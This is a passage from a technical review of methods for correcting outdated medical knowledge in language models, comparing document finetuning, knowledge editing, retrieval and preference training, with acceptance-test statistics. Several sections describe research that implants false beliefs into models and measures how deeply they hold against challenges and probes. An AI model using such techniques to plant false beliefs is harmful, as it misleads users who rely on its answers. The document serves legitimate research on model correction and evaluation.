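Slocum and colleagues used the method to test whether an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. They call this belief depth and measure it in three ways. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

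The tests of distant reasoning measured whether the model used the fact in tasks that depended on it but didn't ask about it. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out.

To test how well the implanted falsehoods held up when challenged, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. To examine the model's internal representations, they used probes like those of Wang and colleagues, and a stricter kind that searched for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge.

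Researchers compared document training with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Generated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in tasks and distant reasoning | Yes, except for the most implausible facts | Mostly no | Yes, but less for the most implausible facts |
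| Survived challenge | Often abandoned | Mostly no | Yes, except for some of the most implausible facts |
| Looked true to an ordinary probe | Mostly yes | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Escaped the stricter probe | No | No | Only the most plausible facts |

Longer reasoning had little effect on the facts that documents had implanted. A Qwen model given up to about 1,200 tokens to think changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it mentioned the common advice of 350°F but still chose 450°F.

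The brittle claims were those that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used the cube when solving physics problems, but identified the claim as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A model can therefore use a claim in an applied task and reject it when asked directly, or the reverse.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the team had to split each detailed story into short statements. Medical guidelines would also have to be split this way, though, so the result is still relevant to medicine. The graders also left out answers that didn't clearly support either version, and 24 facts are a small sample.

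Prompting worked better than the overall result suggests. A persuasive prompt got the model to use the claim in practical tasks about as well as training on documents did. Prompting failed mainly when someone challenged the claim, and the claims tested were false. Such challenges are less likely to be a problem for a system that puts a true guideline in the input.

### What false facts reveal about true corrections

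Nearly all of this evidence comes from implanting falsehoods. A true correction should be easier in some ways, because the model's other knowledge often supports it, and so will the search results and documents it is given later. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to the false version before training explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. A model trained on text about NICE-SUGAR already assigns some probability to the current glucose target. A model with a mid-2026 cutoff probably assigns very little to a fast algorithm for 3SUM, so this correction may need more training documents.

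The main difficulty is that an overturned claim can have much more text supporting it than the facts in these experiments. One of the false claims was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Few articles would have contradicted it, compared with years of protocols recommending tight control. The cake result is more encouraging, because many recipes give 350°F and the model still used 450°F in other tasks. But no experiment has measured how the number of texts supporting a real medical claim affects the number of documents needed to displace it.

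Resistance to challenge can also both help and harm a corrected model. If the record contains a mistake, or the evidence changes again as it did for hormone therapy, the model may keep asserting the implanted claim to a user who is right. When Wang and colleagues put a description of the true facts in the system prompt, the models' multiple-choice answers reversed, but their open answers changed much less. The same resistance would help if a doctor pasted in a hospital protocol from 2006, but it would do harm if the document were a newer guideline.

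### Whether documents should mention the reversal

Someone correcting a model can write documents that give only the current claim, or documents that explain what doctors once recommended and why they stopped. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Slocum and colleagues put warnings on their false documents. One warning stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer one identified which parts were false.

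The warnings weakened the most implausible claims and had little or no effect on the rest. The models could recognise the warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, yet training on those documents still implanted the claims. Gracia found the opposite for documents in the input, where labels helped models choose the right version. Training a model on a 2004 insulin protocol with "outdated" written at the top is therefore unsafe, because the model still learns the old target from the rest of the text.

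A proper account of the reversal differs because the whole text argues for the current claim. The experiment doesn't show that such accounts backfire, but other results suggest they shouldn't make up the whole collection. Documents worked better when they were consistent and reinforced the claim directly. The credibility of the people and institutions they named made no difference, so repeating "according to NICE-SUGAR" may add little. The generated documents also used unusually many words expressing surprise, and models trained on them often named the implanted fact when asked for a surprising belief. A model should instead treat 140 to 180 as routine practice.

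Leaving out the reversal completely would risk losing the history. A sensible mixture for tight control might look like this, although no study has tested it:

| Material | Treatment of the old claim |
|---|---|
| Insulin orders, nursing protocols, quality reports | Leave it out and use the current target as routine |
| Textbook pages and guideline commentary | Give it with its dates, the Leuven result and the NICE-SUGAR result |
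| Questions about practice in 2005 | Give 80 to 110 as the correct answer for that year |
| Questions about unchanged intensive care advice | Leave it out |

The documents should also present each fact in both directions. Training on "the usual target for critically ill adults is 140 to 180" makes the model more likely to produce the range after the description, but doesn't directly make it more likely to produce the description after the range. The model may therefore fail when asked which patients the range applies to. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

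### Training against the outdated answer

Another approach is to include the old claim in training as an answer to reject. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) first train a model on generated news articles, then on pairs of answers to the same question. The preferred answer gives the new fact with its reasoning, while the rejected one gives the outdated fact, a made-up one or an unnecessary "I don't know".

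For these pairs they use direct preference optimisation, the method that negative preference optimisation adapts for unlearning. Its loss is

L = −ln σ(β × [ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, q₁ and q₂ are the original model's probabilities for them, and β is a setting. If β is 1, the loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.12 once the preferred answer is twice as likely as before and the rejected one a quarter as likely. Zheng and colleagues add a term that rewards the preferred answer's own probability. They use it to keep the model from drifting too far from the original and to preserve its ability to follow instructions and its safety behaviour.

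The retraining method was tested mainly on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, such as a typhoon and its effects. After learning 542 facts, three small models answered 65% to 79% of questions correctly. Models that instead received the facts in their input averaged 54% to 63%. The retrained models were much better at explaining consequences but worse at direct recall, especially of exact figures such as wind speeds. Adding ten retrieved facts to the input fixed the recall problem. For a correction that depends on a number, such as a blood sugar target, retraining the model and also supplying the guideline in its input therefore makes sense.

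Most of the invented facts had no older version to replace. Zheng and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to a correction, though it replaced true facts with false ones. They changed 100 existing facts in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on questions whose answers should have changed and on similar questions whose answers should not have.

| Training pairs | Unseen questions affected by the changes | Questions that should stay the same |
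|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | 2% | 54% |
| Changed facts only | 76% | 10% |
| Changed and unchanged facts | 77% | 52% |

Training only on changed facts probably taught the model to avoid whatever answer it already knew. Including unchanged facts prevented nearly all of the resulting damage without weakening the correction. Anyone correcting a model should therefore also train it on questions about related advice that still holds, and set aside other such questions for testing.

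### Damage elsewhere

General ability also declines without general training material. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama only on the event data, its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 22.8% to 14.0%. When half the preference data came from a general collection, it scored 24.8%. OLMo 3 recovered only part of its loss on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, where its score fell from 40.9% to 35.5% and then rose to 37.4%.

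Document training can also make a model bring up the new claim where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false fact about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug in advice on careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also put the same tag in front of every generated document and excluded the tag from the training penalty, so the model learned to raise the subject mainly after seeing the tag.

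With too much restraint, the model may not use the claim. *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a set of notes from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes models that recalled a fact when asked but ignored it in tasks. The team dropped the tag, and sometimes the web pages, to make the facts more prominent. It also got better results from documents that resembled the task. For insulin, this means including many complete order sets, which seems safer than making the model mention glucose everywhere.

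The size of the model may affect the balance between updating related beliefs and preserving unrelated ones. *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a model with 3 billion weights updated related beliefs to match a new one but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion weights preserved unrelated beliefs better but did not always update the related ones.

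Apollo's notes report other side effects. One model ended 2% to 10% of its answers in gibberish, probably because the training documents weren't formatted as conversations, while another model had almost no such trouble. Scores on general benchmarks also fell. Another researcher replied with a description of training on the documents before the final stage that turns a model into an assistant, and reported no loss of ability. Only someone who can rerun that final stage can use this method.

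Generated documents can contain invented evidence. This matters more for a medical correction than for an experiment on false facts, because a model trained on made-up trials might cite them to doctors. Apollo's collection mentioned a "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times because the writing model kept reusing the name. Zheng and colleagues extract the factual statements from their articles, check them against one another and a database, and rewrite the text where needed. Anyone making a medical correction should check the documents in the same way against the sources in the record, and remove any study, author or figure that isn't there.

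Corrections made this way may last longer than edits. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned corrected models on mathematics and found no loss of the implanted beliefs. But *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), which taught models one invented fact after another, found that whether a model retains a fact depends on how later facts are trained. When a new correction is needed, retraining on it together with all the earlier ones is safer than training on it alone.

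## Choosing an intervention and checking that it worked

The first correction to try is usually adding a current document to the model's input, followed by retraining if the model still uses the old claim. This order is based partly on studies that delivered the same medical updates in several ways. None of these studies covered all four interventions, and most of the models they corrected were small, so anyone making a correction still has to test the result.

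### Retrieval, editing and fine-tuning on the same updates

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, August 2026) compared three of the interventions. The researchers took recommendations from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres, and kept those that the small model Qwen3-4B rejected. They then supplied them by retrieval, knowledge editing, or fine-tuning on four kinds of exam question.

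The two main tests were SEER-Bench and HealthBench Professional. The team built SEER-Bench from an American cancer registry, with 1,992 cases covering 16 types of cancer. Each case describes a patient but leaves out one part of the cancer's stage, such as whether it has spread to the lymph nodes, and the model has to work out the missing part. HealthBench Professional uses real conversations with clinicians to check whether the model kept its general medical ability.

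| Update to Qwen3-4B | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | General clinical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| CARE (retrieval with extra training) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |
| RECIPE (editing with stored prompts) | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuning, fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
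| Fine-tuning, multiple select | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fine-tuning, short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Fine-tuning, extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |

RECIPE nearly matches the best fine-tuned model on staging, and the one-point gap could be chance, but the two differ on the other measures. After the RECIPE update, the model gave the right stage for the wrong reasons in 14.6% of cases, up from 6.9%, and its general clinical score fell by more than half. AlphaEdit did similar damage and hardly improved staging.

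Basic retrieval also lowered the general score, although it didn't change the weights. The system put the three closest passages before each question, and passages about cancer guidelines probably distracted the model from questions on other subjects. Turning retrieval off would restore the original score, but an edit to the weights can't be switched off in the same way.

An extended matching question gives several related cases and one shared list of answers that mixes current and outdated advice. For tight glucose control, the list might contain "start insulin, aim for 140 to 180", "start insulin, aim for 80 to 110", "consider 110 to 140" and "no insulin yet". The cases could be a ventilated patient with repeated readings of 215, a heart surgery patient in a unit that rarely sees hypoglycaemia, and a patient at 150. The model has to learn which advice fits which patient, including the exceptions.

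The contrast between similar cases seems to matter, because the extra cases in each question don't fully explain the advantage. When the team gave the single-case formats just as many cases, training took about 2.7 times as much text and staging accuracy still reached only 62.2% to 63.4%. Putting unrelated cases together in the matching questions lowered their result to 62.5%.

### How far to trust that comparison

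SEER-Bench is only partly a test of overturned knowledge. Going back to an earlier staging rule would change the answer in only 2.5% of its cases, about 50. On those cases, the best format raised accuracy from 56% to 62%, or about three more correct answers. The "outdated" advice in the training questions was whatever Qwen3-4B had preferred to the current recommendation, whether or not it came from an old guideline. Some of the updates may therefore have filled gaps in the model's knowledge rather than replacing outdated knowledge.

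All the authors work for Xunfei Healthcare, which develops medical AI, or for its joint laboratory with a university. The main model has only 4 billion weights. The winning format also came first on related models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, but larger models may respond differently. *PromptCD* (2026) found that corrections placed in the input became less effective as models grew or received more training.

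The results of a rerun on Llama 3.1 8B look wrong, so they don't provide the independent support they were meant to. Each of the 18 staging scores is exactly 0.4 points higher than the corresponding Qwen score, and on another test all nine liver cancer scores are exactly 4.0 points higher. Two different models would almost never produce that pattern. The table probably contains an error, and until someone explains the pattern, the main results deserve less confidence too.

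### An outdated answer key

That other test, MedGUIDE, is based on the 2024 NCCN guidelines. When experts compared its answers with the latest guidelines, 92.2% of the liver cancer answers were still correct, but only 43.8% of the lung cancer answers were. One question concerns a woman with advanced lung cancer and a HER2 mutation. The answer key lists standard drug treatment. The current guideline also offers zongertinib, a drug that targets the mutation, but a model that chooses it is marked wrong.

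After Qwen3-4B was trained on extended matching questions, its score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on the liver questions and fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the lung questions. On SEER-Bench's lung cases, which have an up-to-date answer key, its score rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

A model that followed current guidance perfectly would score only about 44% on MedGUIDE's lung questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%, so it must have chosen the outdated answer on at least 41% of the questions, unless the options left out the current answer.

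But a low score doesn't show that a model is current. The corrected Qwen model scored 23.2%, well below 44%, so on at least a fifth of all the questions, its answer was wrong and the key was still right. AlphaEdit, which damaged the model's general ability, scored 20.8%.

Anyone using an older benchmark should first check its answer key and separate out the questions whose answers have changed. For those questions, the tester should count how often the model gives the old answer and how often it gives the current one. If old answers become rarer and current ones more common, the correction is working. If both become rarer, the model has probably lost knowledge.

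### A second comparison, with more methods

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on five models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The updates were 283 cancer trial results published since 2025, delivered in 48 weekly batches. Each result stated whether one treatment did better than, worse than or the same as another.

The table gives the average change across the five models, in percentage points, for five of the methods. For the last row, the team skipped the search and gave the model the abstract of the right trial. SEEKR is a fine-tuning method that replays some earlier updates.

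| Method | Same question | Reworded question | Treatments in reverse order | Treatment recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −10.3 | −16.9 | −17.7 | −21.2 |
| MEMIT | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −18.5 |
| MEMOIR | +60.1 | +51.2 | +13.9 | −1.7 |
| SEEKR | +64.3 | +50.9 | +27.5 | −0.4 |
| Word-matching search | +11.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Right abstract supplied | +27.6 | +19.0 | +23.4 | +39.8 |

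Fine-tuning carried over best to the reversed comparison. But none of the 12 methods meaningfully improved treatment recommendations, which are closest to what a doctor would ask for. Supplying the right abstract did improve them, although it gave the model the comparison the grader checked for.

Search failed because it rarely found the trial. The right evidence was among the top three results for 40% of the direct questions and for none of the recommendation cases, which described the disease without naming the treatments. For a known reversal, a developer can avoid this problem by attaching the correction record to every request on the subject. A doctor's request about insulin in intensive care would then always include the record, however it was worded.

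Before the updates, the models scored 35% on the direct questions, close to what guessing among three answers would give. They were mostly learning something new, so this study also provides little evidence about displacing an old belief.

### Combining retrieval with preference training

*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* comes closer to that problem because it tests whether models reject outdated advice. Its benchmark, ConflictMedQA (called DriftMedQA in the paper's first version), is built from 195 current recommendations on HIV and related infections and on diabetes. The researchers wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each recommendation, then used a language model to turn the current and "outdated" versions into a total of 4,290 patient scenarios.

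GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. Ministral 8B rejected 80% of the outdated recommendations but, judging by its overall score, endorsed at most about 40% of the current ones. None of the three could reliably tell current recommendations from outdated ones. GPT-4o had the best average of the two rates, at 65%, while a model that endorsed everything or rejected everything would get 50%.

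The conflict ratio measures contradictions directly. It is the share of pairs in which a model endorsed both versions, counting only pairs in which it endorsed at least one. Ministral had the lowest ratio, at 34%.

The researchers then tried retrieval from a collection of the 195 current recommendations, and direct preference optimisation, which trained the model to favour the current version of a recommendation over the outdated one. They could train only three small models this way, and continued until each had memorised every pair.

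| Conflict ratio | Before | Retrieval | Preference training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 34% | 40% | Lower than before | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 70% | 43% | 26% |

Retrieval made these two models worse at rejecting outdated advice, even though the search found the right recommendation 92% of the time. The models may have treated the outdated advice as confirmed because it closely resembled the retrieved text. Combining retrieval with training gave the best overall accuracy and the fewest contradictions in all three models.

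Training alone did little to reduce Llama 3 8B's contradictions, despite perfect memorisation. This is another reason to test cases as well as direct questions. The study didn't measure damage to unrelated knowledge, and its invented outdated advice lacks the years of supporting articles that a real old claim has. Still, the results are a good reason to try training and retrieval together when retrieval alone fails.

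### A procedure for choosing

The first step is a closed-book test, which shows whether the model hasn't learned the current claim or has learned it but doesn't apply it. The choice of intervention then depends on five factors.

1. Urgency. If the old claim could hurt someone now, put the correction record in the model's input today. A slower method can follow.
2. Access to weights. Without it, the choices are retrieval, a vendor's fine-tuning service or a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.3% on SEER-Bench with no update, above every corrected version of Qwen3-4B.
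3. Number of claims. Editing is worth considering for a few simple facts. Retraining makes more sense for a whole guideline or a claim with many consequences, and retrieval can handle either if the right record reaches the model.
4. Exceptions. If the current claim has conditions, use a document that states them or training cases that cover them. Editing and unlearning handle exceptions badly.
5. Undoing the correction. Keep a disputed claim in a document, where anyone can change it. If training is necessary, use an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the originals unchanged. Detaching it removes the correction, along with any others trained into it.

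| | Retrieval override | Knowledge editing | Unlearning | Corrective retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's input | The weights | The weights | The weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Speed | Same day | Fast per fact, but needs full testing | Slower, with careful choice of what to forget and keep | Slower, with training material to write and check |
| Best suited to | Most corrections, especially urgent or disputed ones | A few facts without exceptions | A withdrawn claim with no replacement | Many claims, or one with many consequences |
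| Exceptions | Good, if the answer includes them | Poor | Poor | Good, if the training cases include them |
| To undo it | Remove the document | Reapply the other edits to the original weights | Restore the earlier weights | Detach the adapter or restore the earlier weights |
| Main danger | The document is missing or the model ignores it | The old claim survives in related answers | The model invents a replacement | Advice that hasn't changed changes too |

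For tight glucose control, this means attaching a record to every relevant request, then using preference training on patient cases if the model still writes the old target. The corrected record-keeping period in the EU directive is simple enough to edit into the model, but a document would be easier to maintain. The 3SUM result has many consequences, so retraining suits it better than an edit. Until the model is retrained, a short document should explain which hardness results no longer follow.

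### The acceptance test

According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers have traditionally tested edits on the edited prompt, paraphrases of it and unrelated prompts. A model could pass all three checks and still write insulin orders with the old target. An acceptance test therefore needs more than these three checks. The tester should set a pass mark for each check before seeing any answers, and should run the same test on the uncorrected model for comparison.

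| Part | Example for tight glucose control | The model passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | What sugar level should we run an intubated patient at? | Gives the current range |
| Dependent cases | Write a nurse's insulin chart, or estimate next year's insulin use | Doesn't assume 80 to 110 |
| Historical questions | What would a typical 2006 protocol have aimed for, and why? | Gives the old range and the Leuven result |
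| Mistaken pushback | Leuven found fewer deaths, so give me 80 to 110 | Keeps the current range and explains the later evidence |
| Justified pushback | The user pastes in a newer guideline with a different range | Uses the new range with its conditions |
| Nearby knowledge | What is a healthy person's blood sugar before breakfast? | Still answers roughly 70 to 100 |
| Unrelated abilities | Mathematics, other medicine, following instructions | Does about as well as before |

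The historical part matters even when the weights haven't changed. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) gave models a collection of facts from 2024 and 2025, then asked about earlier years. Basic retrieval cut GPT-4o's accuracy on those questions from 61.3% to 9.9%. Their own retrieval system also has the model write down relevant events it remembers from earlier years. It scored 64.0% with that step and 6.3% without it. A prompt that tells the model to use only the supplied documents could easily cause the same loss.

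Tests need to include both users who wrongly dispute a correct answer and users who rightly correct a wrong one, since a model that never changes its answer would pass only the first kind of test. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly test models with correct, incorrect and contradictory documents. They found that the strength of fine-tuned biomedical models lay partly in using correct documents while resisting incorrect ones. Some test conversations should last several turns, because a user may repeat an objection.

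For unrelated abilities, the tester should compare the same questions before and after the correction. If b answers changed from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, out of n questions, the net loss and its approximate 95% interval are

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

Suppose an intervention changes 30 of 500 answers from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The net loss is 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 5.6. The intervention probably did some damage, but the test is too small to show how much.

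The whole test has to be repeated after every later update, compression or change to the search system. In MedKIT, SEEKR's average gain was 51 points on the latest updates and 30 on earlier ones, while MEMOIR's fell from 47 to 17. Between tests, a hospital can audit a sample of the model's real insulin orders, much as audit and feedback programmes do for doctors.

### How many prompts are enough

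If the old target appears in none of 300 independent test answers, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/300, or 1%. That may still be too high, because a hospital with 10,000 insulin requests a year could get as many as 100 orders with the old target. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no old answers.

If x of n answers contain the old claim, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

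[x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)] ÷ (n + 3.84)

With six old answers in 300, the observed rate is 2% and the interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. The model would pass if the tester had set a limit of 5%, but the result would be inconclusive if the limit were 3%.

These calculations assume that each prompt is an independent sample of how people will use the model. Three hundred paraphrases of "What is the target?" don't meet that condition. A model that has memorised the answer will probably get nearly all of them right, and none of them would show whether it still uses the old range in insulin charts.

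A rough correction for related prompts is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of wordings for each case and ρ measures how closely the results for those wordings agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. Thirty cases with ten wordings each make 300 prompts. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent ones, and a perfect score limits the failure rate only to about 5.5%. With the same ρ, 300 wordings of a single case are worth about two.

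ρ can't be estimated from a perfect score, so the cautious approach is to count cases rather than wordings, and to treat a case as failed if any of its wordings fails. With no failures in 30 cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%. Testing 300 different cases is better than testing more wordings of the same few.

When a correction covers many claims, the tester should also report the failure rate for each one. With 50 claims, an overall failure rate of 2% could mean that every claim fails occasionally or that one fails every time.

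If a model fails, the developer should use new prompts for the next test. If the developer keeps adjusting the correction until the model passes the same 300 prompts, the model may be right only on those, and the 1% limit no longer applies. Someone who doesn't work on the correction should therefore keep some of the test prompts from the developer.
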